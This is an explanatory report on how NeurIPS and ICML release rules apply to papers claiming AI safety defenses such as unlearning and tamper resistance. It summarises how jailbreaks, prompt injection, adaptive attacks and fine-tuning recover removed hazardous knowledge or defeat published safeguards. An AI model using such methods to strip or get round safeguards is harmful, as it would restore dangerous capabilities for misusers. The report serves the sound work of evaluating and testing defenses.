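# Conference rules on code and model release, applied to AI safety defense claims

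## Defense claims and what is needed to test them

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Some of these papers contain defense claims, which are claims that a technique makes a model resist attack, misuse or the recovery of removed knowledge. The model is now usually a large language model, a program that produces text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights. Anyone with a checkpoint can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose.

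Authors usually apply their defense to an existing base model, whose weights may be public or private. Some then publish only the paper, while others also release the code or the finished checkpoint. An artifact is anything beyond the paper itself that the paper's results depend on. How much an outsider can find out about a defense depends on which artifacts are available and on what the authors claimed.

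### Three kinds of claim, three attackers

No defense holds against an attacker who can do anything, so a defense claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, adds the attacker's goals to this list and argues that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses household safes as a comparison. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, so a break-in that takes several hours does not refute the rating.

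Robustness to hostile inputs is the oldest of the claims. The attacker controls only the model's input. For an image classifier, the claim might be that no sufficiently small change to a picture's pixels will make the classifier mislabel it. For a language model, the hostile input is text. It can be a jailbreak, where users word a request to get around the model's refusals, or a prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, a chatbot's developers might report that it will not explain how to build a bomb, however the user phrases the question.

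*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only the model's text, those who also see the scores it assigns to possible next words, and those who have the weights. An attacker with the weights may still attack only through inputs, but instead of guessing can, at least in principle, compute which changes to an input push the model toward the forbidden answer.

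Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, write the ideal as

$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where A is the training procedure, D all the training data, D_f the part to forget, and U the unlearning procedure. On the left is the model after unlearning. On the right is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted data. For a large model, retraining from scratch to get the right-hand side costs too much, so authors measure something cheaper.

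*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. It introduces 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons work, and a method for making a model forget the biological and cyber parts. The method reduced the score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The threat model was an attacker who reaches the model through an API, the owner's online interface, and sees only text and scores. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance.

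Still, a low score can have several explanations. The model may still have the knowledge but no longer output it under ordinary prompts, it may retain a weakened version, or it may match a model that was never trained on the data. None of the methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed achieved that last result.

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives further training by someone who has the model's weights. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The owner of a hosted model can screen its inputs and outputs, but screening does nothing against a person who downloads the weights and changes them. Both *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) make this point.

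One defense claim might be that a model that fails questions about bioweapons will still fail them after an attacker has fine-tuned it on biology papers for hundreds of steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) makes a claim of this form. The paper assumes an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but only enough computing power for something like 500 steps. It also assumes that nobody will spend a significant fraction of the original training budget, because an attacker with that much money could train a model with no safeguard in it. The claim does not cover jailbreak prompts.

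They also require the model to stay useful. Without this requirement, a defense could pass by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the safeguard very hard to remove but leave the model useless. The definition in *TamperTest*, a framework for running such tests, likewise requires the model to uphold its safety constraints under adversarial fine-tuning and keep its general capabilities. There is some disagreement about which attacks the tests should cover. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning alone is too narrow a test, since people who run a downloaded model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

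The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defense. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the threat model can be important research but is not a break. If someone downloads the unlearned models that Li and colleagues published and trains the hazardous knowledge back in, that does not refute the claim about attackers with API access. But it would be a serious mistake to cite that claim as a reason why an open-weight release is safe.

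### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

To find out how often a classifier labels pictures correctly, a tester runs it on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures and takes the average. Ordinary statistics give the likely error. A defense claim has a different logical shape: no attack within the threat model succeeds. For hostile inputs, one of the measures that Carlini and colleagues give is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

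Here x is an ordinary input and y its correct answer, x′ is any altered input within a distance ε of x, f is the model, and L measures how wrong its output is. The outer average is easy to estimate, but the inner maximum is hard because the tester cannot try every x′. The tester has to use the worst one found, which gives only a lower bound on the worst behavior that exists. For text, there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

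Random trials are unlikely to find rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testing tamper resistance means looking for the worst case among whole training runs, which can use any data, learning rate and duration that the threat model allows, and each attempt takes computing time.

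One successful attack is enough to refute a defense claim. A failed attack may mean that the defense works or that the attacker did a poor job, and the result looks the same either way. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak method on two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. It extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. They called this a signal of resilience, which is fair, but only for one attack method and two prompts.

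### What an outsider can check

A reader who has only the paper can check its reasoning, including whether it states a threat model and whether it reports attacks designed for this particular defense. Carlini and colleagues list some sanity checks that a reader can apply to published results. A bigger attack budget should produce more successes, doubling the number of attack steps should make no further difference, and an attack with no limit on how much it may alter the input should eventually succeed every time. If even the unlimited attack fails, the attack is probably flawed. A reader cannot use these checks to catch a mistake that the authors never noticed and so never wrote down.

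Code shows exactly what researchers did, which a paper with a page limit often leaves vague. Qi and colleagues discovered from one defense's code that its developers had turned off the random shuffling of the attacker's training data, so every repetition of the attack came out the same. With only the code, an outsider has to train a model before attacking it, which can cost more than a small laboratory has. If the code is missing too, testing takes much longer. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-tested defenses from the 2018 edition of ICLR, another machine learning conference, and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

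Outsiders can query a hosted model but not download it. They can test a claim about API attackers by running real attacks through inputs, subject to the lower-bound problem. They can't inspect the activations, and they can alter the weights only if the owner offers fine-tuning as a service, using the options the owner provides.

A checkpoint lets an outsider do all of this and also fine-tune without restriction. No other artifact lets an outsider test the tamper resistance of the exact model evaluated in the paper, and Carlini and colleagues were already advising authors to release their checkpoints in 2019. A checkpoint also helps test claims about resistance to input attacks. Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned models both through inputs and by tampering with weights or activations. Where fine-tuning recovered more of the removed knowledge, input attacks tended to recover more as well,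 and fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best input attack. A tester with the weights can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve.

### Rerunning, retraining and adaptive evaluation

"Reproducing" a defense paper can mean several jobs, and they answer different questions.

Rerunning means repeating the authors' own test on the authors' own checkpoint. Getting the published number again shows that the authors reported their experiment correctly, which is a modest but useful result. Qi and colleagues did this with checkpoints that the developers of two defenses had released, and found that the published numbers were plausible outcomes of the test. They then tried two changes that required no new ideas about how to attack. They repeated each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices,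 and the worst run could undo most of the protection. They also replaced the developers' training program with a standard, widely used one, which tended to make the attacks stronger.

Retraining means rebuilding the defended model from the description or the code. It tests whether the method works for other people and on other base models, and it is the remaining option when there is no checkpoint. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) built six defenses against malicious fine-tuning on four open-weight models, using the original code where they could get it. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and trained for longer than is usual in such tests. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one of the models, and in several runs the increase in harmfulness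 came with a loss of general ability.

That is strong evidence about the methods as a group but weaker evidence about any single paper, because developers can always reply that the rebuilt model is not theirs. This reply would have some force in one case, where the team took a method designed to unlearn biology knowledge and retargeted it at harmful answers in general. Testing the developers' own checkpoint would remove this objection.

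Adaptive evaluation means testing a defense with attacks designed against it. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, the directions in which a small change most helps the attacker. Some defenses happen to scramble the gradients, so standard attacks fail and the defense looks strong. An attacker who knows this can still exploit the weakness by measuring success with a different formula, or by ignoring the gradients and working from the model's answers to many queries. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive evaluation the most important part of any defense paper, and think tests with non-adaptive attacks have very limited value. Later results support this view. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

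By this standard, Zloczower and colleagues ran a limited test. They kept the data and the objective fixed and varied only the duration, so that nobody could attribute the damage to a tailored attack. A real attacker would have no reason to keep the data and the objective fixed.

### How a paper gets through review

Authors submit a defense paper, like any other, without their names on it, and at ICML neither authors nor reviewers know each other's identities. Reviewers state their areas of expertise, bid on the submissions they would like to read, and assess the correctness and merits of those they receive. The authors then reply. ICML's 2026 schedule allows a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a last follow-up from the authors, each limited to 5,000 characters. An area chair oversees the paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*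 (2026), the way area chairs combine the reviews largely determines the program. Senior area chairs try to keep standards consistent across area chairs, and at ICML they discuss the proposed decisions with the program chairs, who run the selection. If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare a final version for the proceedings. ICML then makes the original submission and its supplementary material public, but it accepts no supplement with the final version, so authors who want to refer to supplementary code or data in that version must archive them themselves and link to them.

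## What NeurIPS and ICML ask authors to release

Under the 2026 rules, neither NeurIPS nor ICML requires authors to release a checkpoint with a defense paper, so a team can publish a tamper-resistance claim at either conference without letting anyone else run the model. NeurIPS makes authors answer a public list of questions about what they share, and ICML considers the availability of code when deciding whether to accept a paper. Only a separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has firm release rules, and most defense papers don't belong in that track.

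### From a code policy to a checklist

Both conferences started by asking for code. For ICML 2019, the program chairs made code submission optional. They treated code as extra evidence that could make results more credible, accepted detailed pseudocode in its place, and promised more visibility to papers with code.

NeurIPS asked for slightly more in the same year. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a program with a code policy, a community-wide challenge to reproduce papers, and a reproducibility checklist that authors completed on submission. Under the code policy, NeurIPS expected code only for accepted papers, by the deadline for the final version.

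Some researchers objected even to this because they had confidential data or proprietary software, or because their experiments were too large for any reviewer to repeat. Others argued that code can contain mistakes, so there is value in rebuilding a method from the paper alone. Pineau and colleagues answered that it is still much easier to verify a result with the code. They also pointed out that many authors from industry did share code, although often only after acceptance. Although sharing was voluntary, about 40% of all authors said they had provided code at submission, and roughly 75% of accepted papers included it in the final version, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*.

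In 2020, NeurIPS described code as "expected but not enforced" for papers with experiments on a new algorithm or dataset, and began to require broader impact statements. The 2021 program chairs combined the two in a single paper checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discuss it. The chairs wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses of their work. They therefore made the checklist a tool for disclosure, which it still is. They framed most of the questions in terms of transparency, accepted "no" as an answer, and told reviewers to reward candor.

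### The NeurIPS checklist in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS paper template includes a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", which can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but answering "no" to some questions is generally not a reason for rejection. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. In the template, NeurIPS tells authors to justify every answer in a sentence or two, but the guidelines page on its website still lists the justification as optional.

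In item 4, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discloses all the information others need to reproduce the main experimental results, whether or not the authors provide code and data. This is the most demanding question about sharing. NeurIPS warns authors who report experiments that reviewers will not take a "no" well. It also requires every submission to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, a released checkpoint, or something else that suits the research.

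What counts as reasonable depends on what the paper contributes. If the contribution is mainly an algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. If it is a new model, other researchers should be able to either use the model or rebuild it, for instance with an open dataset or instructions for constructing one. A defense paper can often be presented as either kind of contribution. A team presenting a new unlearning method is contributing an algorithm, so a good description is enough, while a team presenting a particular hardened model can either give access to it or explain how to rebuild it. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts restricted access, such as access only for registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

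NeurIPS lists hosted access, instructions and checkpoints as options without saying which suits which kind of claim. They are nearly interchangeable for many machine learning results, but not for tamper-resistance claims, because only a checkpoint lets outsiders freely fine-tune the exact model in the paper.

In item 5, NeurIPS asks whether the paper provides open access to the data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors who answer "yes" should give the exact commands and software environment, along with scripts for the new method and the older methods they compare it with. If the scripts leave out some experiments, authors should say which ones and why.

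Authors can answer "no" to item 5 of the NeurIPS checklist, which covers data and code. The NeurIPS guidelines page gives "no because the code is proprietary" as an example. The 2026 template omits that example but keeps the rule that reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for not including code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Item 5 does not mention weights. A reviewer could reasonably argue that a checkpoint is just as central to a paper whose main claim is that a certain set of weights resists tampering, but would have little in the text to support that argument.

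In its code guidelines, NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit the code behind their main results, ideally in a form that runs as it stands. Authors whose code doesn't must explain why. They may cite specialized hardware or paid software libraries, but not a closed library that contains the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution. So a company could not submit code that depends on a secret defense in a closed library and give that as the reason it doesn't run, but it could choose to submit no code.

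In item 11, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models. Authors who release such a model should keep its use controlled, for example by restricting access, adding safety filters, or requiring users to follow usage guidelines. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a good-faith effort. An answer of "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks.

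This item fits defense papers awkwardly. An unlearning paper could name the unlearning itself as the safeguard that makes release responsible, but other people would need the checkpoint to find out whether the unlearning works.

The NeurIPS checklist has no question about threat models or adaptive evaluation. Items 1 and 2 come closest. Under item 1, authors should claim no more than their results support, and reviewers will count a "no" answer against them. Under item 2, authors should state their strong assumptions and discuss what happens if those fail. A careful team would describe there the kind of attacker it had in mind.

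### A paper that releases nothing

Consider an invented paper. A company's research team takes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) and removes its knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. The team claims that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning will not bring the knowledge back. It submits the paper to the main track of NeurIPS and releases no code, data or checkpoint. It could fill in the three items like this:

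| Item | Answer | The team's justification | Why the rules permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | Section 3 describes the method. The appendix gives all training settings and explains how we built the dataset. | The main contribution is an algorithm, and detailed instructions are an accepted avenue. |
| 5. Open access to data and code | No | The code is proprietary. | "No" is acceptable, and the paper does not present a benchmark. |
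| 11. Safeguards | N/A | We release no models or data. | The guidelines concern models and data that authors release. |

Only item 4 is hard to answer. The "yes" would become doubtful if the team also refused to describe the texts used to make the model forget, which is quite possible with virology. Nobody could then rebuild the model from the paper. In tricky cases, NeurIPS invites authors to describe their own way of providing reproducibility, so the team might repeat the experiment on a harmless subject and publish everything about that version. Pineau and colleagues similarly suggested that papers using confidential data add results on an open dataset. This would be a sensible compromise, but an outsider who tested the harmless version would learn about the method, not about the virology model.

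The paper breaks none of these rules. Reviewers may recommend rejection if they find the evidence thin, but they can't do so merely because the code is missing. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, readers will see a "no" and an "N/A" in the published checklist and won't be able to test the model it describes.

Now suppose the team changes its mind and wants the reviewers to have the checkpoint. Models commonly use two bytes for each parameter, so the file size is about

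$$7 \times 10^9 \text{ parameters} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB}$$

The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook limits supplementary material to a single ZIP file of up to 100 MB. The checkpoint is 140 times that size. At two bytes each, only 50 million parameters would fit. Compressing every parameter to half a byte would still leave 3.5 GB, and the compressed model would not be exactly the one in the paper. The only easy case is a defense that leaves a public base model unchanged and trains a small add-on for it. An add-on with 40 million parameters would take 80 MB, which fits.

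The team needs a link for anything else. NeurIPS tells authors to share large datasets through an anonymous web address. Its handbook also allows links to other external material if reviewers can follow them without learning who the authors are. Neither document gives instructions for checkpoints, but hosting the team's 14 GB file anonymously seems to be within the rules.

After the reviews come in, authors reply in text and cannot upload files. NeurIPS also forbids links in these replies, except that authors may send the area chair an anonymized link to code if reviewers ask for it. A reviewer who realizes at this stage that the claim can't be judged without the weights has no clear way to get them, so the team has to think of providing them before the submission deadline.

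Publishing the checkpoint would also bring extra work. The team could no longer safely answer "N/A" to item 11 and would have to describe its safeguards or explain why the model needs none. Under item 13, on new assets, it would have to document the model's training, license and limitations. These requirements are reasonable, but keeping everything private involves the least paperwork.

### How ICML differs

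ICML has no such checklist. In its 2026 author instructions, ICML encourages authors to submit code and states that reproducibility and "easy availability of code" will count in its decisions. As written, this is stricter than the NeurIPS rule, since an ICML reviewer may hold missing code against a paper. But ICML does not say how much it should count, and authors who withhold code don't have to explain why, whereas at NeurIPS they must at least publicly answer "no". It is hard to tell from the rules alone which approach gets more code released.

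Authors can upload code in a ZIP file or put it in an anonymous online repository, as long as the linked version does not change after the submission deadline. ICML also welcomes data in anonymous repositories but gives no instructions for checkpoints.

In its call for papers, ICML sets a broader standard by asking authors to support every claim with "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis". The call doesn't define "reproducible", so reviewers could disagree about whether a defense paper with a detailed description but no artifacts meets the standard.

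ICML also requires an impact statement, a section on the work's ethical aspects and likely social consequences, which does not count toward the page limit. Authors whose work raises only familiar issues can copy a stock statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to think before using this statement, because it will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

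The team with the virology model could hardly use the stock sentence in good conscience. It would have to discuss biological weapons, and probably what would happen if the unlearning failed. But it could do so frankly and at length and still release nothing, because ICML does not ask authors to say in the impact statement what they are withholding or why.

These rules are for 2026 and may change for 2027. ICML was still making small revisions to its 2026 call on December 12, 2025, less than seven weeks before full papers were due, so authors should check the current call shortly before they submit.

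### The Evaluations and Datasets track

NeurIPS is much stricter about release in its Evaluations and Datasets track, called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026, than in its main track. The track covers how researchers test AI systems and the data they use. Papers from both tracks appear in the same proceedings.

Authors in this track must submit code if their main contribution is reusable software whose workings reviewers need to inspect. The examples in the NeurIPS call for papers are benchmark suites, evaluation environments, data generators and software tools. The code has to run, and every reviewer must be able to get it without writing to the lead researcher. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if the authors don't comply. For evaluation tools, NeurIPS instructs reviewers, "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided."

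Authors may leave out the code for analytical or conceptual papers, but they must justify this in a special field on the submission form. Reviewers then decide whether the paper gives enough detail to assess its claims without the code, and may recommend rejection if it doesn't. In the main track, by contrast, "the code is proprietary" is a sufficient reason. NeurIPS also requires the code and datasets for all accepted papers to be public by the deadline for the final version, but it does not say whether this applies to authors it excused at submission.

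The rules for new datasets are just as firm. Authors must host the data on a site that will keep it available long term and describe it in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ allows some exceptions. Authors may share the data through a private link during review, but NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference if the data isn't public by the final deadline. They may also keep part of a test set secret, for instance to keep the answers out of future models' training data, as long as the public part is the main contribution.

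Authors may also gate access to their data, releasing it only to people who apply, are approved and accept conditions. NeurIPS allows this only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data, and only through an established approval procedure. The procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. The example to follow is PhysioNet, a collection of medical data open to anyone who has learned the rules for handling data about people and agrees to follow them. NeurIPS checks the approval procedure as part of the submission. Authors who use gated access to withhold data for reasons other than the public good risk rejection without review.

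Sometimes the problem is that a release lacks access controls. NeurIPS gives reviewers the example of a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that does not seem to restrict access appropriately. A reviewer who isn't familiar with good practice in that field should send the paper to ethics review.

NeurIPS tells authors to choose a track according to their main contribution. A paper that proposes a new defense belongs in the main track, even if it includes thorough tests. A paper that introduces a benchmark for defenses, or audits other people's evaluations of their defenses, belongs in Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS therefore demands more openness from researchers who build tests for defenses than from those who claim to have a working defense. Even in the stricter track, the rules on code and datasets do not expressly cover trained model weights.

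### Access to weights and restrictions on risky models

NeurIPS asks authors in item 9 of its checklist whether their research conforms "in every respect" with its Code of Ethics. The Code has three clauses on sharing, and an author with a risky model may find it hard to satisfy them all.

In its clause on access, NeurIPS considers it important that researchers who release artifacts also make available what others need to understand them, including code, software versions, weights and training settings. The stated purpose is "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". Under the clause on responsible release, models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that people must accept before they get access. Under the clause on reproducibility, every submission should come with enough information to reproduce its results. This can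 include code, data, weights "and/or" a description of the computing resources, so authors can meet it without sharing weights.

The invented team's choices show how the access and release clauses can conflict. If the team puts the virology checkpoint on a public website, outsiders have everything they need to scrutinize it. But if the unlearning then fails, anyone who can fine-tune a model can recover the knowledge the team meant to remove. If the team instead publishes its code and training settings but keeps the weights, it avoids that danger, but nobody can audit the model. The team can cite the access clause to defend the first choice and the release clause to defend the second, and NeurIPS does not say which clause prevails.

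The conflict affects authors who try to be open, and the team could avoid it by sharing nothing. NeurIPS wrote both clauses for authors who release something, so they barely apply to a team that keeps its code, data and weights private. Only the reproducibility clause still applies, and a full written description satisfies it.

The Code's language is fairly mild. NeurIPS introduces these clauses as proposals for reducing harm and mostly writes about what researchers "should" do. But NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates the Code, and adds in the handbook that it may investigate after publication, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' home institutions. Authors seem unlikely to face these penalties for choosing the wrong side of an unresolved conflict, but they have no ruling to rely on.

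ICML's *Research Ethics* page adapts the NeurIPS Code but has no clause of its own on releasing or restricting weights. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify the risks of their work and give reasons for their decisions. For a fuller discussion of its ethics categories, ICML refers them to the NeurIPS Code. This seems more like a reading suggestion than a decision to adopt every clause.

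Gated access seems to satisfy both NeurIPS clauses, since approved researchers could examine the weights while the public could not. But the Code does not specify who should approve applicants, how quickly, or on what grounds authors may turn someone down. The conditions in the Evaluations and Datasets track answer some of these questions, but NeurIPS wrote them for datasets, with medical records as the main example. A gate like PhysioNet's is meant to admit almost anyone who learns the rules, because it guards against careless handling by well-meaning people. Some applicants for the virology model may instead lie about why they want it, and a short course and a signed agreement would do little to stop them.

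## What reviewers check and how often results can be reproduced

Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML judge a defense paper mainly by reading it. Neither conference requires them to open the supplementary material, run the code or attack the model. An outsider can therefore infer from acceptance that a few researchers found the written evidence convincing, and perhaps nothing more. Outsiders often lack the code they need to test the defense themselves, because some authors release none and those who do rarely release all of it.

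### What a reviewer has to read

Suppose the invented company does submit its virology paper to NeurIPS, with code in the ZIP file. Reviewers will score the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. NeurIPS allows them to read the supplementary material and ICML (2026) encourages its reviewers to do so, but neither conference requires it.

The main text of a NeurIPS submission is limited to nine pages, so a reviewer who follows every rule but doesn't read the code could miss a fault like the unshuffled attack data that Qi and colleagues found.

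Reproducibility affects the score. NeurIPS and ICML both list "inadequate reproducibility" as an example of a reason to reject, and NeurIPS reserves its top score for papers with exceptionally strong reproducibility. But reviewers can judge this from the text, by asking whether an expert could rebuild the work from the description. ICML encourages this approach by noting, under presentation, that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results.

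Neither review form mentions threat models or adaptive evaluation. ICML's soundness criterion comes closest, since it has reviewers check whether the experiments really test the paper's hypotheses and whether its claims follow from the results. Reviewers who know the security literature will take this as a reason to ask for attacks designed against the defense, but others may be satisfied by a long table of standard attacks that failed.

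Even a reviewer who notices the gap has a lot of discretion. NeurIPS uses "limited evaluation" as its example of a weakness for both a borderline accept and a borderline reject, and the reviewer decides whether the paper's strengths outweigh it.

### Running the code and asking for more

Reviewers can choose whether to run submitted code. NeurIPS warns them that nobody has vetted the code and it may contain security vulnerabilities. It advises running the code in a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, or on a cloud machine without network access. It also warns that websites linked from a paper may record visitors' IP addresses, which could help authors guess who their reviewers are. This risk applies to large checkpoints because they have to be shared through a link. ICML's reviewer instructions contain no similar advice about running code.

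NeurIPS and ICML both require reviewers to keep submitted code confidential. NeurIPS also forbids them to give it to any language model that the conference hasn't approved. In 2026 the easiest way to check an unfamiliar codebase is to give it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, but NeurIPS reviewers can't do this unless the conference supplies the agent. They can't give the job to a student either, because NeurIPS doesn't allow sub-reviewers. ICML lets some reviewers use language models to help understand papers and polish reviews, but forbids them to distribute submitted code.

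ICML's 2026 schedule also gave reviewers only four weeks, from February 12 to March 12, to review all their assigned papers. A reviewer with suitable hardware could fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights in that time, but that would be far more work than either conference expects.

Asking the authors is easier. NeurIPS suggests three to five questions per review and wants reviewers to explain which answers would change their score. A reviewer of the virology paper could ask for the checkpoint, although NeurIPS lets authors send links during the discussion only for code. The reviewer would more likely ask the team to run an attack missing from the paper. Authors can report new results in their replies, which can be up to 10,000 characters per review, but the decision is still based on the original submission. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers that authors may not have the computing power for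 large experiments at short notice.

An extra attack run by the authors is better than none, but the result depends on how hard they try to break their own defense a few weeks before they learn whether the paper has been accepted.

Area chairs have more influence. Before the authors reply, the area chair at NeurIPS writes an initial assessment that lists what might change the decision. NeurIPS gives a missing critical baseline (a comparison the paper needs) as an example of what to include, and unreasonable requests for more experiments as an example of what to leave out. If the authors resolve everything on the list, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper. An area chair who considers adaptive evaluation essential can therefore make acceptance depend on it without any change to the rules, though another could just as legitimately consider the same request unreasonable.

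NeurIPS publishes the checklist, the reviews and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper. Anyone could count how authors of published defense papers answered items 4, 5 and 11, on reproducibility, open code and safeguards, and how often a reviewer asked for a checkpoint. But rejected papers become public only if their authors opt in within two weeks, so the count would mostly miss papers rejected for withholding too much.

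### The ethics flag

A NeurIPS reviewer or area chair who suspects a breach of the Code of Ethics can flag the paper. A separate committee of ethics reviewers then writes comments, which the paper's reviewers and area chair take into account. The authors can respond to these comments. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

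NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper for ethics review not to lower their score as well, because the flag already means that the paper might deserve rejection if the concern proves right. Ethics reviewers are meant for doubtful cases. Reviewers should take obvious problems straight to the area chair, who can ask for a revision or reject the paper. One of the examples is a paper that fails to discuss dual-use implications, meaning the ways in which useful research could also serve harmful ends.

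The procedure matters to the virology team mainly if the team plans to release something. A reviewer who learns that the checkpoint will go on a public website could flag a major concern about safety and security, and the ethics reviewers might recommend access controls. The form's eight categories of major concern cover matters such as privacy, discrimination and environmental impact, and none really applies if the team withholds everything. A reviewer could argue that an untestable safety claim is itself a safety concern because somebody may rely on it, but that would stretch the safety category considerably.

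As the form stands, an ethics flag can lead a team to release less, and it is hard to see how it would have the opposite effect. ICML's form also has an ethics flag. One of its categories, responsible research practice, includes documentation as an example, which comes slightly closer to addressing missing evidence.

### How often authors release code

The best recent estimate of code sharing across NeurIPS comes from *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues. They randomly sampled 100 papers with experiments from the 2025 main track and found retrievable code for 87, so the true share is probably between about 79% and 92%. Pineau and colleagues reported roughly 75% for accepted papers in 2019. That figure was not restricted to papers with experiments, so the two are not strictly comparable, but code sharing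 has probably become more common without a rule that requires it.

Iversen and colleagues then used a language model agent to compare each paper with its code. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or code that differed from the paper's description. The agent could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers.

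Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial, so most of the discrepancies it reported are real. The check didn't measure how often the agent overlooked code that was there, so the 8% may be somewhat too low. Even so, a "yes" to the checklist's question about open code does not guarantee that the code is complete. Iversen and colleagues note that reviewers rarely verify these answers because reading an unfamiliar codebase takes more time than volunteers have.

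Counts that deal only with defenses are smaller and older. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, collected 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024 at conferences and journals in security, machine learning and computer vision. They looked for code, and then for instructions that covered the software setup, the commands to run and the adjustable settings. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of papers:

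| What the authors provided | Papers | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Code with full instructions | 12 | 24% |
| Code with partial instructions | 14 | 29% |
| Code with no instructions | 2 | 4% |
| No code for their experiments | 15 | 31% |
| Theory only, no implementation | 6 | 12% |

That makes 28 papers with code, or 57.1%. Without the theoretical papers, which were included even though one of the selection criteria was a clear empirical study, the share is 28 of 43, or 65%. Some of the published code needed further programming or debugging before it would run. The sample covers several years and many venues, so it can't show how authors at NeurIPS or ICML behave under the current rules.

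*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can break published defenses against hostile inputs. Its developers selected 211 defense papers that linked to code and differed enough from one another, and could reproduce 46 of them, or 22%. That figure covers only papers with linked code, so it doesn't measure how often code is released. It also partly reflects effort, because a team that spent longer on each codebase might have got more of them to work. But it suggests that a link to code is a poor guide to whether an outsider can get a defense running.

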